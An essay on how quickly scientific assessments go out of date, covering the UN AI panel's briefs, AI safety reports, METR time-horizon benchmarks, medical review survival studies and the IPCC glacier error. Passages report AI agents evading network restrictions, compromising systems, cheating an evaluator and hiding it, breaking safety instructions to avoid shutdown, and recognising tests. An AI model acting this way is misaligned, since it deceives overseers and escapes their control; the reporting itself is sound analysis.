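Besides its annual report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may write thematic briefs on any issue it considers necessary, according to its *FAQ*. It may also update the General Assembly on its work up to twice a year, but these updates are progress reports to governments, and the mandate does not require them to contain new evidence. Only the briefs can serve as interim updates to the annual report, and the panel decides whether to write any.

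Members had about four months to produce the preliminary report, from their first meeting on 3 March 2026 to publication on 1 July. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Governments heard a briefing on the panel on 19 June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026), but the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. Members describe the report as reflecting their broad agreement, and none has to endorse every point. IARC's experts, by contrast, can have a significant minority opinion reported, which shows readers where a judgment is most likely to change.

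The panel called the report a baseline for wider consultation with outside experts. Much of that consultation comes after publication, whereas at the IPCC outside experts comment on drafts. This is a sensible trade-off in a fast-moving field if the comments lead to visible changes. UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* repeats the panel's promise to update the report progressively through the year, with briefs on developments as they arise.

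Members also listed areas where they could not yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on individual tasks add up across an economy
- effects on jobs
- chemical and biological misuse by people outside governments
- energy, water and other environmental costs
- the global supply chain behind AI
- whether rules and voluntary commitments work in practice
- long-term effects on people and societies

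Readers can see from a list like this which judgments to expect to change. It would be more useful if the panel had also estimated when the missing evidence might arrive, as the WHO must for an interim guideline. A labour ministry deciding whether to wait for better evidence on jobs cannot tell from the list whether it would be waiting six months or five years.

### What prompted the briefs

In July the panel planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, and possibly on sectors such as courts and financial markets. It said the list was not complete. The two briefs it has published since cover other subjects.

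The Hugging Face breach prompted the first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published on 21 September. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents also got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The paper draws on both companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It came out about two months after the incident ended, a little less than the ten weeks between versions of the WHO's COVID-19 guideline.

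The brief added important evidence from outside the laboratory. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues had cautioned that evidence of AI systems misleading their evaluators came mainly from laboratory settings. The UN panel's July report likewise relied on laboratory studies for its finding that AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. By September, Bengio could cite evidence from a real system. The brief gave no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its press release that this uncertainty was not evidence that the systems would stay controllable.

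In late November the panel published a second brief, on how countries can build the capacity to use AI. This one seems to have followed the diplomatic calendar, since it came out just before a UN summit in Barbados. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports its main finding, that besides building frontier models, countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build narrower ones. UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports another finding, that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with few digital resources.

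The capacity brief also restates a judgment from July, when the panel wrote that scientists could not say with confidence whether productivity gains on particular tasks would add up to gains for whole economies. In November the panel still described the economy-wide gains from frontier models as uncertain. An economist at a finance ministry can take this as a sign that the panel's view had not changed in nearly five months. But she would have to find it in a document about a different subject, because the panel does not keep a list of its July findings with the date it last checked each one.

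The panel also does not seem to have a procedure for reported errors. It has promised to post later versions of the September brief at the same address and list the earlier ones below, so anyone who has cited the first version will be able to find it and see that a newer one exists. The panel has not promised to explain each change, so readers would have to compare the files to find out whether a new version fixed a typing mistake, corrected a misread source or added a new investigation.

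### People who revise their own work

Panel members serve for three years from February 2026. If they all complete their terms, the people who wrote the preliminary report will also write the next two annual reports. Bengio has chaired every version of the International AI Safety Report. Continuity makes fast work possible because nobody has to find and brief new experts before each publication. It also means that the people who made a judgment decide whether it was wrong. IARC tries to avoid this by convening a new group for each evaluation. In Prendergast and Stole's model, experienced advisers in this situation revise too little.

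The two AI assessments are only a partial check on each other because some of the same experts worked on both. Besides Bengio, the UN panel's members include Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were both senior advisers to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. The panel's July report also cites that edition. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between groups that worked separately, and an outdated finding in one can pass into the other.

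### Slower and narrower assessments

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) has the longest interval between editions of any standing AI assessment. Its organisers convene a new panel every five years to assess the state of the field and its effects on society. Panels reported in 2016 and 2021, and the schedule puts the third study in 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months after the 2021 report came out, so for most of its time as the current edition, the report was out of date on the mass use of chatbots.

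Five years between editions is too long for a judgment about which current systems are dangerous, but it suits questions whose answers change slowly, such as how AI research is organised or what people misunderstand about it. The 2021 panel answered standing questions that later panels can answer again, which makes change easy to see across editions. Questions whose answers change slowly have a small h in the formula for the best interval, and studying them every five years may be cheaper than studying them annually without being much less accurate.

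The UK's AI Security Institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. The report draws on two years of the institute's own tests of more than 30 leading models and describes how performance changed in areas such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It is closer to the climate indicators of Forster and colleagues than to an IPCC assessment, since it tracks a limited set of measurements and does not weigh the whole literature. AI measurements are harder to keep comparable, though, because testers have to replace a test once most models pass it, while the planet's energy imbalance is the same quantity every year.

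The institute is also part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, so its staff know both the measurements and the assessment that uses them. This means new results lead to revised judgments sooner, but it also makes the measurements and the assessment somewhat less independent of each other.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks drawn from classifications published by others. They sort each entry by cause and subject, such as misinformation or discrimination. The first version, in August 2024, held over 700 risks from 43 sources, and by 2025 the database had grown to more than 1,600 risks from 65. The researchers log each version and review suggested additions twice a year.

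This fixed schedule with a public log is clearer than anything the two international assessments have, but the repository's task is much easier. Its editors record that somebody has described a risk but don't judge how likely it is, so they would have no judgment to revise if a new paper argued that a listed risk was negligible.

### Deadlines for developers

AI companies reassess their own models more often than any panel does, because each new model calls for a new assessment. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage severe risks as their models improve, according to Bengio and colleagues. Many of these documents set triggers for reassessment based on how a model is growing. In the first version of its framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every sixfold increase in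 effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips, and fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The growth trigger gives a model that grows suddenly an early review, and the time limit ensures that a model improving through many small changes is eventually reviewed too. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version that calls for published risk reports every three to six months. Because a company can change its own schedule whenever it chooses, these intervals are weaker commitments than a legal duty.

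The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets a firmer schedule. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must review its safety framework at least every 12 months and give the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. The company can skip the six-month update if, for example, the model and what people can do with it have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The code also requires lighter tests between full assessments, at points the company sets in advance.

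California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their published frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This small rule is useful because it lets outsiders see whether a company loosened a standard and why. Neither international AI assessment has an equivalent duty to explain a changed judgment.

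Incident deadlines are shorter still.

| Rules | Deadline after the developer learns of an incident |
|---|---|
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

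Suppose a developer learns at noon on 1 March 2027 that one of its agents has caused a serious cybersecurity breach that endangers no lives and falls under all three sets of rules. The developer must tell New York by noon on 4 March, the AI Office by 6 March and California by 16 March. When it reports, it may know little more than that something went wrong. The reports are meant to let officials respond, and an early one that turns out to be wrong does little harm because few people see it.

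Companies and regulators need these fast schedules, but the results are not scientific assessments, because nobody weighs the whole literature to produce them. A developer examines its own model to decide whether to release it, usually without independent reviewers and against thresholds it has chosen. An incident report describes one event.

Assessors can use companies' test results and incident reports as evidence if they can see them. The February 2026 judgment on biological misuse relied partly on companies' tests before release, and the UN panel's September brief relied partly on what OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed. The panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. California keeps individual incident reports out of its public records and will publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. A report that reaches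 the state within 15 days could therefore take up to a year to reach a scientific panel, unless the company publishes it sooner.

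## Studies of how quickly findings go out of date

Medical researchers have measured how long published judgments last using survival analysis, a method also used to study how long patients live. They take a set of reviews or guidelines, define what counts as out of date, and record when each one reaches that point. The analysis also includes judgments that are still sound when the study ends, since they have lasted at least that long. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI findings, but repeated scores on the same tests allow a rough comparison.

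### Reviews, guidelines and single recommendations

Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 systematic reviews from 1995 to 2005. Each review pooled trials of a drug, device or procedure, and a typical one covered 13 trials and about 2,700 patients. The team searched later evidence for signs that the review needed updating. These included numerical changes, where the result for a main outcome or for mortality gained or lost statistical significance, or the size of the effect changed by at least half. They also included qualitative signs, such as new information about harm.

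Shojania (2007) looked for qualitative signals by comparing the wording of the old review with that of newer reviews, guidelines, textbooks and "pivotal trials". A trial was pivotal if it had at least three times as many participants as the largest earlier trial or appeared in one of five leading general medical journals.

Half of the 100 reviews had a signal within 5.5 years. Seven already had one on the day of publication, 15 had one within a year and 23 within two years. After publication, about eight of the original 100 went out of date each year. This steady rate resembles what would happen if a discovery had a small chance of overturning a judgment each month.

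Delays before publication explain the seven reviews that were out of date from the start. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 reviews indexed in a medical database between 2009 and 2011. The median gap between the last search for evidence and publication was eight months, and the longest was nearly four years. When Shojania's team counted from the last search instead of from publication, only 4% of reviews had a signal within a year.

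Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, assessed 17 of the US agency's guidelines that were still in circulation, judging each as a whole. They searched for newer evidence and wrote to the 170 members of the original panels, 71% of whom replied. They counted a guideline as out of date if the evidence and the experts' judgment together called for an update. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the team could not reach a conclusion on the last. They estimated that half of such guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years and that 90% are still valid at 3.6 years. They advised checking every guideline every three years. In its own report on the same guidelines, the agency (AHRQ, 2002) recommended withdrawing almost half of them.

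Researchers in Spain took 113 individual recommendations from four national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity, and searched about four years of later research for studies that could prompt an update. They counted a recommendation as expired from the date of the first such study. The search returned 39,136 references, of which 69 could prompt an update, and these affected 25 recommendations.

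| What researchers followed | What counted as out of date | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years | Half out of date after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 systematic reviews | A large change in the result, or new information that would affect treatment | 15% | 23% | Not given | 5.5 years |
| 17 US guidelines | New evidence and expert judgment that called for an update | Not given | Not given | Under 10% | 5.8 years |
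| 113 Spanish recommendations | One new study that could prompt an update | 8% | 14% | 19% | More than 4 years |

A similar analysis of guidelines for the health service in England and Wales found that 14% were out of date after three years and half after five.

These figures depend heavily on whether the unit is a single recommendation or a whole guideline. If each recommendation has an 8% chance of going out of date in a year, and the chances are independent, a guideline with 20 recommendations has an 81% chance of containing at least one outdated recommendation after a year. A panel might still reasonably call that guideline valid if the other 19 hold. A full IPCC assessment, with thousands of findings, almost certainly contains some outdated ones within months.

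The figures also depend on who judges the studies. The Spanish team found that clinical experts and a specialist in research methods barely agreed on which studies could prompt an update. Their agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers would probably disagree in a similar way about whether a trigger such as "compelling new evidence" had been met.

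New evidence seldom reversed the outdated judgments. It changed the direction of only one of the 113 Spanish recommendations, on drugs for depression, while most of the 69 studies changed the quality of the evidence. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* found that only 3% to 9% of updates to Cochrane reviews led to different results and conclusions. Cochrane's policy was to update reviews every two years, so many updates probably had little new evidence to add. Signals for updating are therefore much more common than reversals, and a body that fully re-evaluates a judgment at every signal will do a lot of work for few changed verdicts.

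### Fast and slow topics

In Shojania's sample, reviews on heart and circulatory disease went out of date 2.7 times as fast as the others. Reviews whose trials disagreed went out of date about twice as fast as those whose trials agreed. Reviews of more than 13 trials stayed current longer than smaller ones.

An average hides these differences. Suppose a body maintains ten judgments, of which two go out of date after one year and eight after eight years. A five-year review cycle is shorter than their average life of 6.6 years, but it leaves the two short-lived judgments out of date for four years in every five, and the body spends most of its effort re-examining eight judgments that are still right. *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* (Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues, 2001) makes the same objection to fixed review dates, which come too early in slow fields and too late in fast ones.

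Sorting topics into fast and slow in advance would help only partly, because Shojania's team found no feature of a review that reliably predicted a signal within its first two years. The team had more success with regular searches. One method combined a simple subject search with a search for papers related to a review's three newest and three largest trials. It caught most of the important new evidence, and a person typically had to read through 71 new records per review. The Spanish team's whole process, which included a survey of experts, an exhaustive search and the assessment of what it found, took 43 people about 1,170 hours. The simpler search takes little enough work to be repeated often.

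Shojania's team surveyed 19 organisations that produced or funded systematic reviews. Thirteen had no formal policy for updating, and thirteen estimated that more than a fifth of their reviews were out of date.

### A checklist for updating

Cochrane's own policy has changed with experience. It first aimed to update a review whenever new evidence appeared, then every two years, and later according to need and priority. In 2014 it brought together review authors, editors, statisticians and guideline developers to agree on a common approach. Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *When and how to update systematic reviews*, published the result as a checklist with three steps:

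1. Check whether the question is still current, whether people use the review, and whether its methods were sound. If nobody needs the answer any more, there is no reason to update. If the question matters but the methods were poor, it is better to start a new review.
2. Look for new methods, new studies and other new information, such as longer follow-up of patients in an old trial.
3. Judge whether any of this would change the review's findings or its credibility enough to justify the work.

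New methods can change a conclusion even when the data stay the same. A review of iron supplements in areas with malaria reported no significant difference between iron and a placebo, which left readers unsure whether iron was safe. The reviewers then applied GRADE ratings and could state with high certainty that iron does not cause extra cases of malaria.

Credibility can justify an update that changes no findings. A review of mass deworming in developing countries had found little or no effect. A trial with two million children then found no effect on deaths. The review was updated to include it anyway, because readers would have distrusted a review that left out by far the largest trial. Other reviews need no further update because their questions are settled. A 2001 review of a rehydration solution for children with diarrhoea led the WHO to recommend the solution worldwide, and health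 services have adopted it.

Garner and colleagues concluded that "mechanical rules appear unworkable" and that each decision about updating is a judgment about one review at one time. They listed several tools for predicting whether new studies would change a conclusion, but the tools had received little testing outside the teams that built them. Their checklist allows a body to use a mechanical trigger to decide when to reexamine an assessment, as long as people decide what to change. They also asked publishers to keep every old version available.

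### Benchmark scores

Assessors of AI rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) compared the top scores at the start of 2025 with those in October, when they published their first Key Update.

| Measure | Start of 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions by experts in over 100 fields | About 5% | About 25% |
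| FrontierMath, problems that take mathematicians hours or days | About 10% | About 25% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions | About 75% (December 2024) | 85% |
| Reproducing known software vulnerabilities in one attempt | Under 10% | Almost 30% |
| Software and research tasks that the best system completes half the time | About 40 minutes | Over two hours (August) |

Shojania's team treated a change of at least half in the size of an effect as a signal that a finding was out of date. Under that rule, four of these five figures went out of date in about nine months, while most of the medical reviews lasted for years. The fifth, the GPQA score, could not have met the rule, because a score of 75% can rise by at most a third. A body that sets a numerical trigger for AI findings therefore has to check that scores on the test can still change enough to meet it.

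### Time horizons and doublings

The last row of the table gives a time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR describes the calculation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt a set of tasks, and the average time of their successful attempts at each task is used as its length. A model then attempts every task about six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours, since models usually finish much faster than people.

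Time horizons have grown exponentially, so the usual summary is their doubling time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in July 2026 that they were doubling every four to seven months, a range that covers several estimates with different starting years and sets of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for its original 170 tasks and for a revised set of 228.

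An example shows how much the choice of doubling time matters. Suppose an assessment has a cut-off at the end of November 2025, when the best model has a horizon of about five hours, and the next edition comes out 14 months (about 426 days) later. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon doubles about 3.3 times in that period (426 ÷ 131), so it grows nearly tenfold (2^3.3).

| Period and set of tasks | Doubling time | Doublings in 14 months | Growth | A five-hour horizon becomes |
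|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original tasks | 196 days | 2.2 | 4.5 times | About 22 hours |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 2.6 | 6 times | About 30 hours |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 3.3 | 9.5 times | About 48 hours |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 4.8 | 28 times | About 140 hours |

Even at the slowest rate, the figure is more than four times too low when the next edition appears. At a doubling time of 131 days, a horizon grows by half in about 77 days, which would count as a signal under the medical rule. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared about 65 days after its cut-off, so a horizon in it would have been nearly out of date when it was published. The formula for the best interval between revisions assumed that harm grows linearly with age, and an exponential trend makes long intervals worse than that formula suggests.

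METR released new measurements in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

### When the capability changes

Most of the October 2025 scores changed because models got better. Forecasts went out of date for the same reason, sometimes within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under about 15 hours. Cotra had deliberately gone above the long-run trend, which pointed to just under 20 hours. By early March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. With ten months of the year left, Cotra called the forecast much too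 conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

### When the test stops working

A score can also change while the model stays the same. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it added 73, removed 15 and changed 53. Some of the old descriptions were confusing, some tasks let models score points without doing the work, and some scoring had errors. When METR measured 14 models again, the horizon of one version of GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the horizon of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

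On the revised tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, 50% longer than GPT-5's. The revision had raised GPT-5's own figure by about as much as this gap between two leading models. An analyst who compared GPT-5's old figure with the new one for Opus 4.5 would find a horizon 2.3 times as long, and would mistake part of the effect of changing the test for AI progress. Measuring old models again, as METR did, is the only direct way to separate progress from changes in the test. The revised tasks came out on 29 January 2026, five days before the second edition of the International AI Safety Report and two months after that edition's cut-off.

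The revised tasks soon became too easy as well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55, and that only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. When a test runs out of hard tasks, progress looks slower than it is, and readers may take an old figure as current.

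METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research have also become harder to measure.

### When the finding was weak

Some figures were too uncertain from the start to support much confidence. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had measured how long people take on only five of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. In March 2026 it also corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which counts as an erratum.

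Several analysts have tested how much the measurements depend on METR's choices. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people's times would put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This suggests that an assessor can state the rate of growth with more confidence than the horizons themselves. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more, because METR's own revision cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

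Equal growth in time horizons may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

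A finding can also be accurate about a benchmark but a poor guide to real work. The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The extrapolations were based on other benchmark scores, so the ratios do not show that METR's own measurements are wrong by that much. But if an assessor uses benchmark trends to update a judgment about what AI can do in offices, frequent updates could make that judgment less accurate.

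### Findings that have lasted

Judgments about the limits of evaluation have gone out of date much more slowly than scores. METR's first paper on time horizons, published in March 2025, found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues cautioned that high benchmark scores do not always carry over to real applications and that some models could detect when they were being tested. In July 2026, the UN panel still considered evaluation methods underdeveloped. In November, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real work from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. By then, 20 months after METR's paper, the best time horizon had risen from under an hour to at least 16 hours.

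These findings are about the tools evaluators have, so a better model does not make them out of date. It may even strengthen them, because models that recognise tests are harder to evaluate. The findings could still change quickly if someone invented a much better way to test AI.

Narrower claims about what models cannot do go out of date faster. In METR's November measurements, its staff judged that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" on that task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. An assessor who wrote in 2025 that AI could not design good evaluations would have been right, but should probably recheck the claim within months.

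### Signals and decisions

Survival studies record when new evidence appeared, but they don't show whether an earlier update would have changed anyone's decision. Many doctors read new trials themselves, so their practice can be current even when a guideline is out of date. Doctors may also ignore a prompt update, leaving their practice out of date. To measure the value of updating, researchers would have to compare what doctors prescribed with and without the new version, which is much harder. Shojania's team also judged whether reviews needed updating without help from specialists in each subject, who might have dismissed some of the signals.

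The studies also count only published evidence, so a recommendation on a neglected disease may go unchanged for decades because nobody has tested it. In the Spanish study, recommendations that attracted many new papers were more likely to need updating. The others may have been more reliable, or fewer people may simply have checked them. AI findings have the same problem. Measurements of AI on software tasks are precise and frequently updated, but its effects on long-term mental health, for example, take years to study, so a judgment about them can look stable for lack of data.

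How much an old figure matters also depends on the decision it is used for. Suppose a government requires extra safety tests for any model with a time horizon above eight hours, and the latest assessment puts the best model at five. If the best model's time horizon then doubles to ten hours, the rule applies to it, and an official who relies on the old figure will miss this. Two more doublings would make the published figure eight times too low, but would not change whether the rule applies.

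## Case histories: climate errors and cancer re-evaluations

Survival studies measure how fast judgments go out of date, but not what happens after someone tells an assessment body it is wrong. Evidence on that comes from individual cases. In the best documented one, a false paragraph in a 938-page volume led to an outside review of the entire IPCC.

### How the 2035 date got into print

In April 2007, in the impacts volume of its fourth assessment, the IPCC called the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 or sooner "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. In the next sentence, it projected that they would only shrink by that year, from 500,000 square kilometres to 100,000. They actually cover about 33,000 square kilometres.

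Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010), in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, traced the first sentence to a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine story about an unpublished study. That study gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The second sentence seems to be a miscopied version of a 1996 forecast for all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, which gave the year as 2350. To vanish by 2035, the Himalayan glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast as they did between 1960 and 1999.

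Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Drilling Down*, found a closer match in an April 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*, which contains both sentences almost word for word. The article also has a table with an arithmetic error. The Pindari glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year, but the magazine divided by 21 and printed 135. The IPCC also printed 135, while WWF had the correct figure. Two people are unlikely to have made the same error independently, so an IPCC author probably copied from the magazine. A colleague may have added the WWF citation later, when a reviewer complained that the section had only one reference.

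Reviewers nearly stopped the claim in 2006. Six experts read the section in the first draft without criticising it, but the second draft drew 12 expert comments. David Saltz of Ben Gurion University pointed out that glaciers could not disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres. The authors acknowledged that they had missed this but did not change the text. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University cited research on growing glaciers in the western Himalaya, and the authors replied that they had not been able to obtain the papers. When the Japanese government questioned the probability, the authors added the word "likely" to the second sentence.

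Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist and a lead author of the physical science volume, said he had told colleagues about the mistake in late 2006 (Hood, 2010, *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast*). He thought other glaciologists had missed it because they were concentrating on his volume, which interested them more.

### From denial to admission

In November 2009 the Indian government published a discussion paper by the geologist Vijay Raina that attacked the IPCC's claim about Himalayan glaciers. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, called the paper "voodoo science" and complained that nobody had peer-reviewed it, according to ANI's *Pachauri calls Indian govt. report on melting Himalayan glaciers as "voodoo science"* (2010). Cogley and colleagues found a serious mistake in Raina's paper too, its conjecture that the glaciers are responding to the climate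 of up to 15,000 years ago. The Independent also quoted Raina as denying that there was any evidence of climate change. But Raina was right that the IPCC's claim had no basis.

In early January 2010 the chapter's lead author, Murari Lal, also rejected the criticism. He told the magazine *New Scientist* that any error lay with Syed Hasnain, the Indian glaciologist who had written the unpublished study. Hasnain replied that he had been speculating when he gave the date to a journalist, and that the IPCC should not have used popular magazines as sources.

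*The Sunday Times* ran the story on the weekend of 16–17 January. On the Monday Pachauri promised a position within two or three days, and on 20 January the IPCC's chair, vice-chairs and co-chairs issued a statement. They regretted that a paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that its authors had not applied the required standards of evidence. They did not quote the claim, say that the date was wrong or promise an erratum. An MIT Technology Review reporter had to ask Christopher Field, the new co-chair of the impacts working group, what the statement referred to (*Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake*, 2010). A few days later Pachauri called the mistake a "regrettable error" (AFP, *Glacier alarm 'regrettable error'*, 2010). In early February, Banerjee and Collins could still download the section from the IPCC with no warning that one paragraph was false.

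Climate scientists at the blog RealClimate (2010) pointed out that the correction required deleting only two sentences, because the physical science volume already had a sound 45-page chapter on snow and ice. In its errata, the IPCC replaced the claim with the statement that many Himalayan glaciers are retreating, deleted a summary of the claim elsewhere in the volume where it appeared, and changed the Pindari glacier's retreat rate from 135.2 to 23.5 metres a year.

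### The Dutch errors

After reading about the glacier error, a journalist at the Dutch weekly *Vrij Nederland* checked the same volume's claims about the Netherlands. According to the IPCC, 55% of the country was below sea level. The correct figure is 26%, and the other 29% is land above sea level that rivers could flood. The environment minister, Jacqueline Cramer, told parliament that she did not wish to accept any more mistakes, according to DutchNews' *Anger over second climate panel error* (2010). The IPCC admitted this error much faster. Reuters' *UN climate panel admits Dutch sea level flaw* (2010) describes a background note issued on 13 February, and the erratum followed on 27 April.

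Parliament had already passed a resolution on 28 January asking for a check on the reliability of the IPCC's work. Cramer gave the job to the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL). PBL had itself supplied the faulty sentence about the Netherlands in 2005, as it acknowledged in *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010). A commission of the Dutch academy of sciences supervised the review.

PBL's staff traced 32 summary statements about the regional effects of climate change back to the chapters and studies behind them, because they could not recheck a whole volume that hundreds of people had taken five years to write. They found no significant errors in the 32, but they could not adequately trace seven of them to their sources. In one statement, the number of Africans whom climate change would expose to greater water stress by 2020 should have been 90 to 220 million, not 75 to 250 million.

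PBL found another significant error in the underlying chapters. The IPCC had projected a 50–60% fall in the productivity of anchovy fisheries off West Africa, but the figure in the study it cited was for extreme winds and turbulence. PBL also invited experts in the Netherlands to report mistakes through a public website. It received roughly 40 submissions in a month, but only three qualified for the investigation because most concerned a different volume.

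The two organisations described these results differently. The IPCC announced that the review had confirmed its core conclusions, and a note at the end of its press release mentioned a small number of minor errors. *Few fishy facts found in climate report* (Schiermeier) reports that the IPCC's authors also refused to change the figure for African water stress. There was no agreed procedure for settling disputes between authors and critics until the Error Protocol of 2011.

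### The InterAcademy Council review

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review how the IPCC works. A committee led by the economist Harold Shapiro finished its report, *Climate change assessments* (InterAcademy Council, 2010), by the end of August. The committee judged the assessment process successful overall. It blamed the glacier error on authors who had not considered reviewers' comments carefully and on review editors who had not made them do so. Reviewers had sent 90,000 comments on the drafts of the fourth assessment, and authors had to document a response to every one. The committee proposed that review editors pick out the most important issues and that authors answer those in detail.

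It also criticised the IPCC's slow response. The IPCC's leaders explained that the main communications post was vacant and that contact had broken down between the secretariat and the fourth assessment's working groups, which had disbanded. When an organisation disbands its authors after each edition, few people remain who can answer questions about that edition. The WHO's COVID-19 panel, by contrast, stayed in place between versions.

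The committee's main remedies were:

- an executive committee, including three independent members, to act between the yearly meetings of governments and approve minor corrections
- a senior scientist as full-time executive director
- a communications strategy that includes rapid responses and names who may speak for the IPCC
- a policy on conflicts of interest
- a single term for the chair
- numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence

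Governments created the executive committee and adopted rules on errors and conflicts of interest in 2011. They also ruled out newspapers, magazines and blogs as sources. They did not create the post of executive director.

### Damage from the error and from the response

The false date stood for 33 months, from April 2007 to January 2010. Only the last two came after Raina's paper, so a prompt correction in November 2009 would have prevented very little of the misinformation. Cogley and colleagues noted that people, including Pachauri, had often repeated the claim in good faith.

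The number mattered less in practice than the publicity suggested. It did not appear in the short summary for policymakers or in the concluding synthesis report. PBL estimated that over half a billion people draw water from rivers fed by the glaciers, but that the glaciers' net loss of ice supplies only one to a few per cent of that water. It also put the Himalayan share of current sea-level rise at about 2%, and advised that the error was no reason to change Dutch flood policy.

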